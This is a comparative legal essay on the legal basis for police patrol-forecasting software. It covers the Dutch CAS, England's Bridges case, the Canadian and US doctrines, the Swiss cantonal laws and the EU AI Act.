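A 2014 case about silent text messages shows how much the general police duty can cover. Such a message makes a phone contact a nearby mast without its owner noticing, so the police can tell roughly where the phone is. They had sent one suspect about 90 messages in five days. The Supreme Court accepted the appeal court's view that the intrusion was limited. It noted that the messages had given only a partial picture of the suspect's movements, that a prosecutor had agreed to their use, that the records were clear enough in the end, and that the investigation already included other authorised measures. Borgers finds it hard to tell how much each of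 these circumstances mattered. In 2018 the Court applied the same test to a police ruse. According to Crijns (2022), officers had told two robbery suspects about loot that didn't exist, hoping they would discuss the robbery with each other.

Borgers sees an advantage in this flexible rule, since parliament needn't act whenever the police think of a new method. The drawback is that officers can't always know beforehand whether a method is lawful. Some may avoid methods the courts would have allowed, while others may test the limits on purpose.

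The Dutch government described the limit in Internetconsultatie's *Wet gegevensvergaring openbare orde*, a draft bill on gathering online data to prevent serious public disorder. An intrusion is more than limited if it gives a more or less complete picture of some aspect of a person's private life, such as daily habits or social contacts. Officers may read public posts under Article 3, and they may be able to copy a few, but copying many posts from one account soon exceeds the limit. According to Openbaar Ministerie's *Samenvatting advies WBOM ANPR foto's artikel 3 Politiewet 2012* (2022), a summary of legal advice from the Dutch prosecution service, using cameras only for watching is not an intrusion. An intrusion usually begins when the police store data systematically or permanently.

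A patrol car at dusk is far below this limit, because the police learn nothing about anyone's private life from it. The bill also supports treating the patrol separately from the data. Its new powers are for collecting information, and its explanatory notes list sending officers to the right places as one of the things the police can do once they have that information.

### The Crime Anticipation System

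The Dutch police built their own program, the Crime Anticipation System (CAS). According to *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, its entry in the government's public Algorithm Register, they used it from October 2015 and began phasing it out on 1 December 2025. It divided each local team's area into squares of 125 by 125 metres. For each square, it counted incidents of a given type of crime in and around it over the previous twelve weeks, and known suspects of that type of crime who lived nearby.

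A logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating probabilities, then combined these counts. The following version uses invented weights:

score = −6 + 0.5 × burglaries + 0.2 × known suspects nearby

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−score)

A square with two burglaries and five known suspects nearby has a score of −4 and a probability of about 1.8 per cent. With the same two burglaries and no suspects nearby, the score is −5 and the probability about 0.7 per cent. Two squares with identical burglary records can therefore get quite different forecasts because of who lives near them.

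An analyst reviewed the map before it affected patrols. According to written answers published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the analyst might recommend extra patrols or suggest talking to housing associations about better locks. All local teams could use the system from July 2018, and each could choose up to four types of crime. A later set of answers, the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Mutluer (PvdA) en Van Baarle (DENK)* (2022), shows that 160 teams used it for home burglary, 114 for theft from vehicles and 71 for nuisance by young people.

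The police gave two legal bases in the register. They placed the system's use under the daily police task in Article 3, because it helped them decide where to send officers, and the data under Articles 8 and 13 of the Police Data Act. Austria makes the same division, as section 28a covers the patrol and section 58a covers the crime records.

In March 2026 the justice minister, David van Weel, gave a slightly different answer to a member of parliament who had asked which law the police had relied on and which powers the system had in effect extended. He replied in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK)* (2026) that the police must by law accept crime reports and may process them for their daily work under Article 8 of the Police Data Act, so the system had extended no powers. He didn't mention Article 3. He explained why the police may hold and use the data, but didn't address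 whether the software changed what they could do in practice.

Van Weel also left out the known suspects when he described the input as reports from citizens and businesses, plus neighbourhood statistics until 2022. Counting how many suspects live near a square requires their home addresses. The register describes the information as anonymous, which may be true of the finished counts, though perhaps not where a square in the countryside contains a single house.

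Under the Supreme Court's first condition, CAS probably intruded on rights only slightly when it counted burglaries. Counting suspects is more sensitive, but it still doesn't give a picture of anyone's private life, so Article 3 and the Police Data Act would probably cover it too. The second condition is harder for the police to meet. The Court developed it for criminal investigations, and it may not apply to patrol planning. If it did, a judge would ask whether anyone could check what the system was doing. Van Weel conceded that the exact operational value of CAS was unclear and that the criteria set for it no longer met current standards.

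The neighbourhood statistics included income distribution, population make-up and socio-economic status. They contained no personal data, so the Article 3 test hardly applies to them, although they are the inputs that most deserve a political decision. In *Ethical, Legal and Social Challenges of Predictive Policing*, Gstrein, Bunnik and Zwitter (2019) argue more generally that the law on predictive policing concentrates on individual rights and largely neglects effects on groups.

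Even without a statute, the police took some precautions. To avoid a feedback loop, they based the crime history mainly on reports from the public and as little as possible on what officers had found themselves. The statistics office also sent them the share of "non-Western" residents, but they didn't use it in CAS and later blocked its delivery. These were sensible choices, but the police made them alone and could have reversed them. For youth nuisance, reports from the public are also a doubtful safeguard, because they depend on how readily neighbours call the police about teenagers.

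An identity check in a flagged square needs its own legal basis. Article 8 of the Police Act lets officers ask for identification when this is reasonably necessary for the police task, a looser condition than Austria's. Van Weel nevertheless told parliament that a risk score alone could not justify a check. He added that the system led to police action only when there was a specific reason based on current information. This is hard to reconcile with the register, according to which officers could be extra active in a square simply because it was flagged, but he may have been referring to checks and not patrols.

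The newspaper NRC reported in February 2026 that the police had quietly dropped CAS. They gave it up because repairing it would have taken more effort than it was worth; no court or parliament had stopped them. The decade of use therefore shows that the Dutch government considered a general police task a sufficient legal basis, but a court might have disagreed.

The government has been more cautious about online data. Its public-order bill would let a mayor order the police to collect personal data from public websites, but only with a judge's authorisation. By August 2026 the bill was before the Council of State, which advises on legislation. Amnesty International's *Wetsvoorstel gegevensvergaring openbare orde* (2026), a letter to the Council, objects that the police already collect such data despite knowing that they lack a proper legal basis. Patrol software could also end up without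 a proper legal basis if a force gradually added personal data to a burglary map. At some point Article 3 would no longer be sufficient, and people outside the police might not notice.

### Common-law duties in England and Wales

English constables have duties to keep the peace, prevent crime and protect property, which come largely from judge-made common law. The chief constable decides where officers patrol. In 1968, a private citizen went to court to make London's police enforce the gaming laws. Lord Denning left "the disposition of his force" to the commissioner, including how far to concentrate it on a particular crime or area. A court would step in only in an extreme case, such as if the commissioner ordered that nobody be prosecuted for thefts below £100.

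The House of Lords took a similar view in 1998. Animal rights protesters were trying to block livestock exports through the port of Shoreham, and the chief constable of Sussex decided to protect the lorries only on certain days because he had too few officers. The exporters lost their case even though they were trading lawfully. If a chief constable may withdraw officers from a port for that reason, he can presumably use a burglary forecast to choose which street to send a car to.

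British police have used such forecasts widely. According to Amnesty's British section, 32 forces had used place-based forecasting by early 2025. Van Brakel reports that Kent Police stopped using PredPol in 2019. The leading case on new police technology, however, concerns facial recognition.

### The *Bridges* case

South Wales Police set up cameras in public places and used software to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, went past the cameras while shopping in December 2017 and again at a protest in March 2018. His court case was probably the first anywhere about police use of this technology.

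His first argument, much like that of the Austrian critics, was that the police needed a specific statute for the cameras and the software. The police and the Home Secretary replied that the police's common-law powers were enough, and the High Court agreed in *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD* (2019).

The High Court relied on an earlier Supreme Court case about John Catt, an elderly peace campaigner whose attendance at protests the police had recorded. In that case, Lord Sumption held that the police may obtain and store information for policing purposes at common law, but may not use intrusive methods such as entering private property. The High Court considered scanning a face in public to be permitted under this rule. Taking fingerprints is different, because without a legal power it would be an assault.

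*Let's face it*, a commentary on the case from the UK Police Law Blog, supports this by comparing the system to human officers. It argues that there could be nothing wrong with posting scores of officers with perfect memories to look out for up to 800 wanted people, so the police might as well use a computer that does it more cheaply. But the system could match 50 faces a second, or 180,000 an hour. No force has enough officers with perfect memories to do that, so the comparison ignores the scale that makes people uneasy. It works better for the near-repeat map, which one analyst could draw by hand.

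Bridges won in the Court of Appeal in August 2020. *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020) was decided under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. None of his grounds of appeal challenged the finding that the police had a common-law power. But an interference with private life must be "in accordance with the law", which requires more than a power to act. The rules must also be public, let people foresee what may happen to them, and limit officials' discretion.

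The Court of Appeal accepted that a more intrusive act needs a more precise law. It considered facial recognition more intrusive than ordinary observation or photography, because the technology was new and automatically processed sensitive data about large numbers of people whom the police had no reason to suspect. The court identified "two critical defects": no rule determined who could be put on a watchlist, or where the police could use the cameras.

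The second defect seems to apply to patrol software. South Wales Police could put the cameras practically anywhere, and their policies did not require reasonable grounds to think that someone on the watchlist would be there. The court objected because the place determined whose faces the police scanned, so officers who chose the place also chose whose rights to restrict. For example, an officer who chose the street outside a mosque would have chosen to process the worshippers' biometric data.

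A supervisor with a burglary map also chooses where to send officers, but a passing patrol car doesn't process anyone's data. Without an interference with private life, Article 8 doesn't require a law that limits the choice. Critics therefore can't use *Bridges* to demand rules for ordinary patrols, though they can if the police send camera vans to flagged streets. The Metropolitan Police's later policy on facial recognition listed crime hot spots among the permitted locations, so crime records can help to determine whose faces are scanned. If a program identified those hot spots, the legal justification for scanning there would depend partly on the quality of its forecasts. A high burglary risk is also a poor reason to expect the people on a watchlist to walk past.

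Parliament doesn't have to write the missing rules. The Court of Appeal accepted that a force's own policies can count as "law" for this purpose if they are published and sufficiently limit officers' discretion. An English chief constable can therefore provide much of what Adensamer and Klausner want from parliament by publishing a policy, although the police would still be writing their own rules.

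The judgment's ruling on equality probably matters more for patrol software. The Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities to consider how their actions affect equality. The court found that South Wales Police had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex, and that the manufacturer's wish to keep its data secret did not excuse this. The duty applies to everything the police do as a public authority, whether or not it interferes with a right. A force that adopted a burglary map would therefore have to find out whether the map sent patrols disproportionately to particular communities. No court is known to have applied the duty to such a map, but the duty's wording easily covers one.

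The common law is also the legal basis for processing the burglary records. Data protection law requires police processing to be "based on law", and the *Catt* judgment confirms that the police have a common law power to store information. The European Court of Human Rights later found that Britain had violated Catt's rights by keeping records about him, largely because they revealed his political opinions and lacked adequate safeguards. Burglary victims' addresses are less sensitive, so the court's reasoning is unlikely to prevent a force from counting break-ins.

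English law ties a few powers to places. Under section 60 of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994, a senior officer who reasonably expects serious violence in an area can allow officers to search people there without individual suspicion. A forecast of knife crime might influence that decision, although a burglary forecast can't justify it. The forecast could then help to expand what officers may do to people in the street, as with Germany's "dangerous places".

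### The search for a new English framework

The British government no longer wants to rely on this mixture of common law, general statutes and local policy for facial recognition. In December 2025 it announced a clearer legal framework in a ministerial statement that described the technology as valuable but acknowledged legitimate concerns (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics, Facial Recognition and Similar Technologies in Law Enforcement*, 2025). The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) ran until 12 February 2026, and the accompanying *Options assessment* (2025) classes the proposal as legislation.

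Whether patrol software would be included depends on what counts as a "similar" technology. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, wants the framework to cover any policing tool that identifies, monitors or profiles individuals or groups. A near-repeat map does none of this, but a map that uses residents' incomes arguably profiles a group, so JUSTICE's definition could separate the two kinds of software in roughly the right place. In *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation*, Webster (2026), the official commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras, calls the reform a once-in-a-generation opportunity and wants real regulation to come with it.

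In August 2025 the government also announced a research competition to develop a map showing where crime is likely in England and Wales, which it aims to have in use by 2030. If a law covered only biometrics, the common law would still govern such a map.

### Canada and the *Waterfield* test

Canada's test for deriving police powers from police duties comes from an English case, *R v Waterfield* (1963). Two constables tried to stop a man from driving his car away because they thought it was evidence of an offence. He drove at one of them, and the court had to decide whether that constable had been acting in the execution of his duty. It asked whether his conduct fell within the general scope of a police duty and, if so, whether it involved an unjustifiable use of the powers that go with the duty. The court ruled against the constables.

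English judges had used the test to decide whether an officer was acting lawfully, but the Supreme Court of Canada used it to recognise new police powers. In *Dedman v. The Queen* (1985), police in Ontario had stopped drivers at random to look for drunk drivers, though no statute allowed it. The majority derived the power from the police duty to prevent crime and protect life on the roads, because random stops were reasonably necessary for this and each was brief. Chief Justice Dickson dissented, arguing that the police have a duty to prevent crime but may restrict liberty only as far as the law already permits. His position is essentially the Austrian and German one.

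The test now has several steps:

1. The court defines the power that the police claim and the liberty that it would restrict.
2. It asks whether the action falls within a police duty under statute or common law.
3. It asks whether the action is reasonably necessary for that duty. This depends on how important the duty is, how far it requires the interference, and how severe the interference is.

Sending out a patrol car restricts no liberty, so the test ends at its first step and the duty to prevent crime is enough to authorise the patrol. The result is the same as in Austria, although Canadian judges have much more freedom to go further.

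*Fleming v. Ontario* (2019) limits the powers that Canadian police can derive from their duties. In 2009 Randy Fleming was walking to a rally with a Canadian flag, near land in Caledonia, Ontario, that Indigenous protesters were occupying. When some of the protesters moved towards him, police officers feared that he would be attacked and arrested him, although he had done nothing unlawful. He was injured during the arrest and sued.

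The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claimed power to arrest a law-abiding person to prevent others from breaking the peace, for reasons that are relevant to any preventive measure. Such a power would affect people who had done nothing wrong. It would often escape review, because the police would release most of those arrested without charge and no criminal court would examine the arrest. And even an effective measure isn't reasonably necessary if the police can achieve the same result with less interference.

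Suppose the police now want to stop everyone they meet in the flagged streets. In the invented town, even if burglaries happened only around dusk, a flagged neighbourhood would have one burglary in about 127 hours of dusk patrols. Officers who stopped 60 people an hour would stop about 7,600 people per burglary (127 × 60), and the burglar might not be among them. A visible patrol may deter the burglar just as well without interfering with anyone. After *Fleming*, a court would almost certainly reject the claimed power.

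*Dedman* allowed random stops of drivers, but its reasoning doesn't extend to pedestrians, because driving, unlike walking, is a licensed and dangerous activity. In *R. v. Clayton* (2007), the Supreme Court of Canada allowed officers to block the exits of a car park and stop everyone leaving, but a caller had just reported several men with guns there. In *R. v. Mann* (2004), it held that being in a high-crime area matters only if it connects a person with a particular crime, and a forecast burglary doesn't meet that test because it hasn't happened.

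Frequent patrols may still have legal consequences when officers start talking to people. In *R. v. Le* (2019), police entered a backyard in Toronto and questioned several young men from racial minorities. The majority took into account that such communities have more contact with the police, so someone in the young men's position would sooner feel unable to leave. If software sends patrols to the same district for months, the resulting police contact could make a later conversation more likely to count as a detention, which needs a legal basis. The ruling didn't concern software, but it comes closer than Austrian law to recognising the cumulative effect of many small encounters.

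The burglary records raise fewer difficulties. Ontario's privacy law for municipalities, for example, lets the police collect personal information for law enforcement and reuse it for a purpose consistent with the original one. Using burglary reports to plan patrols against burglary is probably a consistent purpose. Vancouver's police announced in 2017 that they were using software to forecast break-ins. No Canadian appeal court appears to have considered whether their general duties cover this use.

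### Deployment as discretion in the United States

American police also need legal authority to act, but a city charter or state law usually provides it in very general terms. New York's charter, for instance, gives the police department the duty to prevent crime and puts its commissioner in charge of the "disposition" of the force. Police would not ordinarily look for a second statute before moving a patrol car or using software to decide where to send it.

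Courts rarely review how police deploy their resources. In *Riss v. City of New York* (1968), a woman had repeatedly asked the police for protection from a man who threatened her, and a hired attacker then threw lye in her face. The state's highest court held that she could not sue the city, because the legislature and the executive should decide how to deploy limited police resources, and judges who awarded damages would in effect be deciding for them. The federal Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Michigan Department of State Police v. Sitz* (1990), a case about roadside alcohol checks. It left the choice between reasonable methods to politically accountable officials, who are responsible for "a finite number of police officers".

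Residents have no constitutional claim to more protection either. In *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), a mother in Colorado asked the police several times to enforce a court order against her estranged husband, who had taken their three daughters. They did nothing, and he killed the girls. The Supreme Court held that she had no constitutional entitlement to enforcement, even though state law appeared to make it mandatory. Her claim was stronger than that of a household whose patrol car has been sent to a flagged area elsewhere, so that household has no such entitlement either.

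The Constitution restricts what the patrol does once it arrives. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures, but driving down a public street is neither. Stopping everyone there would probably be unlawful. In *Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down drug checkpoints because their main purpose was ordinary crime control, and a burglary checkpoint would have the same purpose. Officers can stop individuals on reasonable suspicion, and an area's high crime rate may count as one factor.

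American police also have an easier route to a stop. Under *Whren v. United States* (1996), a traffic stop is reasonable if the driver has committed a traffic offence, whatever the officer's real motive. An officer whom the software has sent to a flagged street can follow a car until its driver fails to signal, then stop it, and the court won't ask whether a forecast was the reason. In Austria, by contrast, the journalist's case was decided on the ground the officer cited for the identity check, which was the wrong one.

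Equal protection, the constitutional rule against discrimination by the state, leaves another gap. Under *Washington v. Davis* (1976), someone who challenges a patrol plan must show that officials intended to discriminate, and unequal effects alone aren't enough. A program that used residents' race would very likely be unconstitutional, but one that sent most patrols to Black districts because of skewed records would probably survive unless officials meant to target Black residents. Poor people have even less protection because the Supreme Court doesn't treat them as a specially protected group. A city could defend a program that gave weight to low income by showing that income had some rational connection with crime.

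The US Constitution places few limits on either the patrol or the data behind the map. The Supreme Court has assumed, without deciding, that a right to informational privacy might exist, but it has never used one to stop police from reanalysing crime reports. In Europe, by contrast, the database needs a legal basis even where the patrol raises no problem.

States and cities can fill these gaps. An Illinois statute of 2003 prohibits public authorities from using methods that have a racially discriminatory effect, even if they do not intend to discriminate. Residents of minority neighbourhoods in Chicago relied on it when they sued over the distribution of police officers, which they blamed for slow responses to emergency calls. A trial judge dismissed the case as a political question, but an appeals court revived it in 2013. The case concerned too few police rather than too many, but the statute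 could also apply to patrol software. Some cities have passed ordinances that ban predictive policing or require approval for it, because the police would otherwise be free to decide whether to use it.

The table applies each approach to the same burglary map. The tests come from legislation and court rulings, but all results in the last three columns are inferences.

| | How a duty can justify a measure | Patrol car in a flagged street (inference) | Burglary records used for the map (inference) | Stopping everyone there (inference) |
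|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Article 3 covers measures that intrude only slightly on rights and don't endanger the integrity of an investigation | Allowed | Allowed under the Police Data Act | Not on a risk score alone |
| England and Wales | Common-law duties carry non-intrusive powers; greater interference needs more precise public rules | Allowed, but the police must check for discriminatory effects | Allowed, on the basis of the common law | Not for a burglary forecast |
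| Canada | The *Waterfield* test: the interference must be reasonably necessary for a police duty | Allowed; the test ends before the question of necessity | Probably allowed as a consistent use | Not allowed after *Fleming* |
| United States | General authority includes discretion over deployment; constitutional limits apply to searches, stops and intentional discrimination | Allowed | No clear constitutional limit | Not allowed for ordinary crime control after *Edmond* |

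## What laws that expressly authorise or restrict such software say

Since 2018, parliaments and city councils in several countries have voted on police use of computer analysis. Adensamer and Klausner demand that lawmakers decide on such software, and these laws show what critics can expect if they do. Most of the laws cover analysis of people, and only a few settle whether police may use forecasts about places to plan patrols.

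### Austria's passenger-data act

In 2018 Austria's parliament expressly authorised one kind of police analysis without suspicion, in the passenger-data act (PNR-Gesetz). Between check-in and departure, airlines must send data on every passenger to a unit at the Federal Criminal Police Office. Section 4(1), in the text published by Parlament Österreich, allows the unit to compare these data with two things:

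- lists of wanted persons and things, and other security-police databases that help to prevent or prosecute the offences the act covers;
- criteria that officials have fixed in advance.

The act is aimed at terrorism and serious crime, but the unit doesn't have to suspect anyone on board. The act doesn't cover forecasts about places.

Critics of patrol-steering software ask for rules that parliament has voted on. The act meets that demand, yet they consider it worse than having no express rule. According to Adensamer and Klausner, it abolishes people's protection against being investigated without cause. They add that it fits neither security policing nor criminal investigation, the two branches of Austrian police law, although legal remedies depend on which branch applies. Adensamer, Tschohl and Lohninger (2018) raised the main objection before parliament voted. In *Stellungnahme zum Ministerialentwurf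 für ein Bundesgesetz über die Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten*, they told parliament on behalf of the digital rights group epicenter.works that the bill meant storing travellers' data without cause or suspicion.

So a vote doesn't satisfy these critics unless the legislature rejects the system. The act is a poor test of democratic decision-making, though, because a 2016 EU directive required Austria to introduce such a system and left parliament to settle the details.

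In a Belgian case in 2022, the EU's Court of Justice upheld that directive but interpreted it narrowly. Adensamer and Klausner had considered it contrary to EU law. According to the court's press release, *The Court considers that respect for fundamental rights requires that the powers* (2022), the directive's powers must be limited to what is strictly necessary. A member state may process the data of all flights within the EU only if it faces a genuine terrorist threat.

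*A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the ruling, describes two further limits. The police may compare passengers only with databases of persons or objects that are sought or under alert. And because the criteria must be fixed in advance, the police may not use self-learning systems that change the assessment without human intervention or review. The court also insisted that a person check every match. This check matters because at least five out of six people whom the automated comparison picked out in 2018 and 2019 were false matches.

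The Austrian wording is broader than this. "Other security-police databases" could include the Security Monitor, which the ruling excludes because it records offences and is not a list of wanted people. *W214 2226813-1/15E*, a decision of Austria's Federal Administrative Court under the act, comes with a list of versions that includes no version of section 4 later than August 2018. Parliament therefore seems to have left the text unchanged, and anyone who reads only the act will think the police may do more than EU law allows.

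### Lucerne's provision on serial crime

The Swiss canton of Lucerne came closer to regulating patrol-steering software. In October 2022 its parliament added section 4sexies to the police act. The Bundesgericht's *151 I 137* (2024), the judgment in which Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court reviewed the section, reproduces its rules:

- The police may run analysis systems to prevent and solve offences that the same offenders commit repeatedly and frequently.
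- They may automatically evaluate the data they need for this, including sensitive personal data, and exchange them with other Swiss police forces.
- The data must come from police or customs authorities.
- The police must delete personal data as soon as they no longer need them, and after five years at the latest. They may keep anonymised results for longer.
- The cantonal government decides which systems the police use, who has access and what categories of data go in.

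In its report to parliament, the government described near repeats as important for preventing crime. It mainly had two existing systems in mind, PICAR for property crime and PICSEL for cybercrime, but said the section would cover others too.

PICAR is a fairly modest tool. Every day the police export possible serial offences from their main database to a spreadsheet, and an analyst transfers them to PICAR one by one before starting to look for connections.

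Fifteen people challenged the section, arguing that its wording would also permit facial recognition and predictive policing and so risk discrimination and feedback loops. Like defenders of the software in Austria, the canton replied that forecasts had always been part of police work and that software now merely helped with them.

In its judgment of 17 October 2024, the court largely agreed with the complainants about the wording. The section didn't define "analysis system" or "automated evaluation", so it didn't exclude systems that combine large databases and generate their own conclusions. The court regarded such data mining as a serious interference because it can build personality profiles from data the police collected for other purposes. Requiring the data to come from the police didn't limit this enough, since police files also cover victims, witnesses and people who report crimes.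 The court therefore found the section too vague for such serious interference, and also disproportionate because it covered offences as minor as shoplifting.

The court nevertheless let the section stand by reading it narrowly. It now covers only simple systems like PICAR, in which people enter the data by hand and people, not algorithms, analyse it.

This result is odd for patrol-steering software, because the government had justified section 4sexies partly with near-repeat forecasting, yet the court counted calculations of where and when crimes are likely among the uses of "intelligent" systems. An analyst in Lucerne may therefore look for near repeats on a screen, but the police probably can't rely on the section for a program like PRECOBS, because it generates the alerts itself. Entering the data for a burglary map by hand would not be a great obstacle, since there are few burglaries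 to enter.

The court's reasons apply poorly to a burglary map, because such a map profiles no one and an officer can check by hand why a simple program flagged a street. A limit based on the data and the results would have separated harmless programs from intrusive ones more accurately than a limit based on who does the calculating. The German Constitutional Court set a limit of that kind in 2023. The Swiss judgment concerns only personal data, so it leaves open whether police could run a program on anonymous counts under their general duties. A defence lawyer might argue, however, that parliament has now regulated the subject and allowed only simple systems.

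Two of the court's additions give critics something they had asked for. In principle, the ordinance or a register of police data processing must name the systems the police use. If security reasons prevent this, the ordinance must at least describe the systems in more detail. And when someone appeals against a police measure, the authorities must disclose that an analysis system was involved.

Like Lucerne's provision, a data-sharing agreement between cantons in north-west Switzerland uses open wording. Kanton Solothurn's explanatory report on the agreement, *Interkantonale bzw. interbehördliche Vereinbarung über den Datenaustausch*, names PRECOBS and describes its seven-day forecasts. The drafters specified the permitted data precisely but left open how programs may combine them, to cover future software. Each database would have its own operating rules and a prior check by the data protection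 authority.

This approach keeps the law from becoming outdated and places limits on the data, which German courts examine first, but it leaves the choice of method to the police. The agreement also came late, as the cantonal governments first commented on a draft after December 2018, when the Zurich city police, Basel-Landschaft and Aargau had been using PRECOBS for about four years.

### Zurich's simple and intelligent systems

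The canton of Zurich was already working on a similar law when the court decided the Lucerne case. The government revised its bill to comply with the judgment, according to the record of the parliamentary debate of 23 February 2026 (Kantonsrat Zürich, *Polizeigesetz, Datenbearbeitung*, 2026). The canton's data protection commissioner took part in the revision and found the new version compliant. The committee recommended the bill by ten votes to five, and parliament adopted it on 30 March.

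Kantonsrat Zürich's *Polizeigesetz (PolG)* (2026), the drafting committee's version, contains two relevant provisions. Section 52a allows the police to use analysis systems for any of their statutory tasks and distinguishes two kinds:

- *Simple systems* follow rules that people have set for the automatic execution of operations.
- *Intelligent systems* use algorithmic decision-making to derive results independently from the data they receive.

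The police may process especially sensitive personal data with an intelligent system only if they have serious signs of a crime, a serious lesser offence or a danger to someone's life. They must use the data for the purpose for which they collected it, unless another law permits a different one. Only specially trained staff may use the system, and they must check its results and log its use. Section 52a bans real-time facial recognition.

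Section 52b deals with serial crime and largely follows the Lucerne text, but permits only simple systems. It limits access to crime analysts and sets the same five-year limit on keeping data.

Parliament disagreed mainly about the word "simple". Leandra Columberg, a Social Democrat who spoke for the committee's minority, accused the government of inventing a new definition after the court had required manual data entry. The definition was not really new, as it closely resembles a passage in the EU's AI Act explaining what does *not* count as artificial intelligence. But the Zurich law's test does differ from the Swiss court's, because it depends on whether a person wrote the rules rather than whether a person does the analysis.

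The table applies both tests to programs that forecast burglaries. Neither the court nor the Zurich parliament classified these programs individually, so the entries are inferences.

| | Lucerne's section 4sexies after the judgment | Zurich's section 52a |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst compares burglaries entered by hand | Allowed | Simple system at most, allowed |
| Program draws a circle around each new burglary | Probably not covered, because the program makes the forecast | Simple system, allowed for any police task |
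| Program learns from past burglaries how much each factor counts | Not covered | Intelligent system, with strict conditions only for especially sensitive data |

The law's largest gap is in the last row. A risk terrain model needs no especially sensitive personal data, so the strict conditions don't apply to it, even though it is "intelligent". The Zurich police could therefore mark poorer streets all year round under section 52a without parliament having voted on whether the software may take income into account. Only the general rules on equal treatment and proportionality would restrict this.

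On 20 August 2026 the lawyer Viktor Györffy asked the Federal Supreme Court to annul the provisions and to suspend them while the case is pending. He had already taken part in the case against Lucerne, and the Zurich committee had heard him as an expert. In *Beschwerde*, Györffy (2026) argues that simple systems can also make predictions and profile people, as banks have long done by calculating credit scores with fixed rules. Parliament rejected a minority motion to delete "analysis" and "large data sets" from section 52a, which suggests to him that the majority wanted more than a better card index. He calls the rule on simple systems a blanket provision because it lets the police use them for any task and with any data.

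This is a good argument about analysing people. If the police may combine any records they hold, it matters little to someone in those records whether the program followed fixed rules or learned its own. The argument is weaker for software that draws a circle around a burglary, which also follows a fixed rule but reveals almost nothing about anybody. For such software, the Zurich definition produces a more sensible result than the judgment did.

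For intelligent systems, Györffy wants the statute to list the analyses the police may not carry out and to include effective rules against discrimination. Such a list would be particularly useful for patrol-steering software because it could exclude income or origin as factors.

No decision on the complaint is known so far.

### German laws on data platforms

Since the 2023 judgment, German legislatures have focused mostly on software like hessenDATA, which merges police databases. On 12 November 2025, the parliament of Baden-Württemberg adopted section 47a of the state's police act, which allows automated analysis of data from different police systems on a single platform. Berlin included a similar power in a large police reform in December 2025, and the federal interior ministry has been working on powers for the federal police forces since summer 2025.

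Baden-Württemberg did roughly what Adensamer and Klausner warn against. Its police signed a contract for Palantir's software in March 2025, about eight months before parliament voted on the law allowing its use. The contract cost around 25 million euros over five years. Parliament could still have rejected the law, but the state would then have been paying for a program its police couldn't use.

These laws don't settle whether police may use patrol-steering software. They cover the search for connections between people, objects and events, and their conditions are meant for serious interference with data rights, which a map of burglary risk doesn't involve.

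German police therefore have detailed rules for a platform that can search case files, while burglary maps still rest on ordinary provisions about police tasks and data. That is defensible for near-repeat forecasting, but it also means that the fierce public debate about Palantir has not covered whether a program like SKALA may use data on rents and incomes.

### Bans and council approval in American cities

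American city councils have written the clearest rules on place-based forecasts. Santa Cruz in California, whose police had used PredPol since 2011, banned predictive policing in June 2020. The ban expressly covers software that predicts where crimes will happen. The council can make an exception by resolution only if it finds that peer-reviewed research supports the technology and that the software will not perpetuate bias.

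This reverses the usual burden of proof, which in Austria falls on critics who want the police to stop using a program. In Santa Cruz, the police would have to show that the program deserves an exception. The existing studies would probably not be enough, since even the Los Angeles experiment on arrests couldn't rule out a bias shared by the algorithm and the human analysts.

Oakland followed in January 2021 with a ban that covers forecasts of places and times as well as of people. It exempts programs that only map past crime, so an officer may send a car to the densest cluster on a map of last week's burglaries, but may not use a program that recommends the same street because of the same burglaries. The exemption sensibly protects ordinary crime analysis, but a simple near-repeat program's forecast may differ from such a map in little more than name.

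In 2020, Pittsburgh chose a milder restriction, requiring its police to get the city council's approval before they acquire or use predictive policing technology. Other cities have ordinances that cover surveillance technology in general. These typically require the police to publish a report on the technology's likely effects and a policy for its use, after which residents can comment and the council votes. Many also require annual reports.

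Such an ordinance is close to what Adensamer and Klausner want, and it can deal with a particular program instead of "analysis" in general. The council can ask whether income is among the factors the program uses and reject the program if it is. This works less well if councillors lack the expertise to question a vendor, or if the police don't regard a product as surveillance technology.

Local rules can also be loosened later. New Orleans banned predictive policing and facial recognition in December 2020 but relaxed its facial recognition rules in 2022, when concern about crime was high. In March 2024, San Francisco voters let police use new surveillance technology for up to a year before the city's legislature must approve a policy for it. Santa Cruz is not known to have repealed its ban.

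### What the EU's AI Act covers

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's 2024 AI Act has banned AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling" of that person or on personality traits. Profiling here means automatically evaluating personal data to predict, for example, someone's behaviour. The police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime.

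The ban is meant to ensure that individuals are judged fairly, by what they have done rather than by what a model infers from their nationality, address or debts. A forecast for an area of 500 homes does not predict what any particular resident will do, so it falls outside the ban. The European Commission confirmed this for place-based forecasts in general in its guidelines of February 2025. The ban can apply if the police use an area's score to rate the people who live there, because they are then predicting the behaviour of individuals.

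In 2023 the European Parliament wanted a broader ban that would also have covered predictions based on a person's location or past offences, and its version lacked the word "solely". That word considerably narrows the ban in the final text, because a system that adds one relevant fact to a profile no longer relies on the profile alone.

Systems that escape the ban may still count as high-risk. The Act's third annex lists such uses by the police, including systems that assess

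- the risk that a person will become a victim of crime,
- the risk that a person will offend, if the assessment doesn't rest solely on profiling,
- personality traits or the past criminal behaviour of individuals or groups.

Most patrol-steering software is probably not high-risk, because place-based forecasts are not on the list and classification depends on a system's intended purpose. If a grid cell contains only one farmhouse, the cell's score is that household's risk of a break-in, which might otherwise bring a burglary map under the first item. But a map for planning patrols is not intended to assess the household. The Dutch Crime Anticipation System was closer to the third item because it counted known suspects living near each square, but its purpose was to rank the squares, not to assess the suspects.

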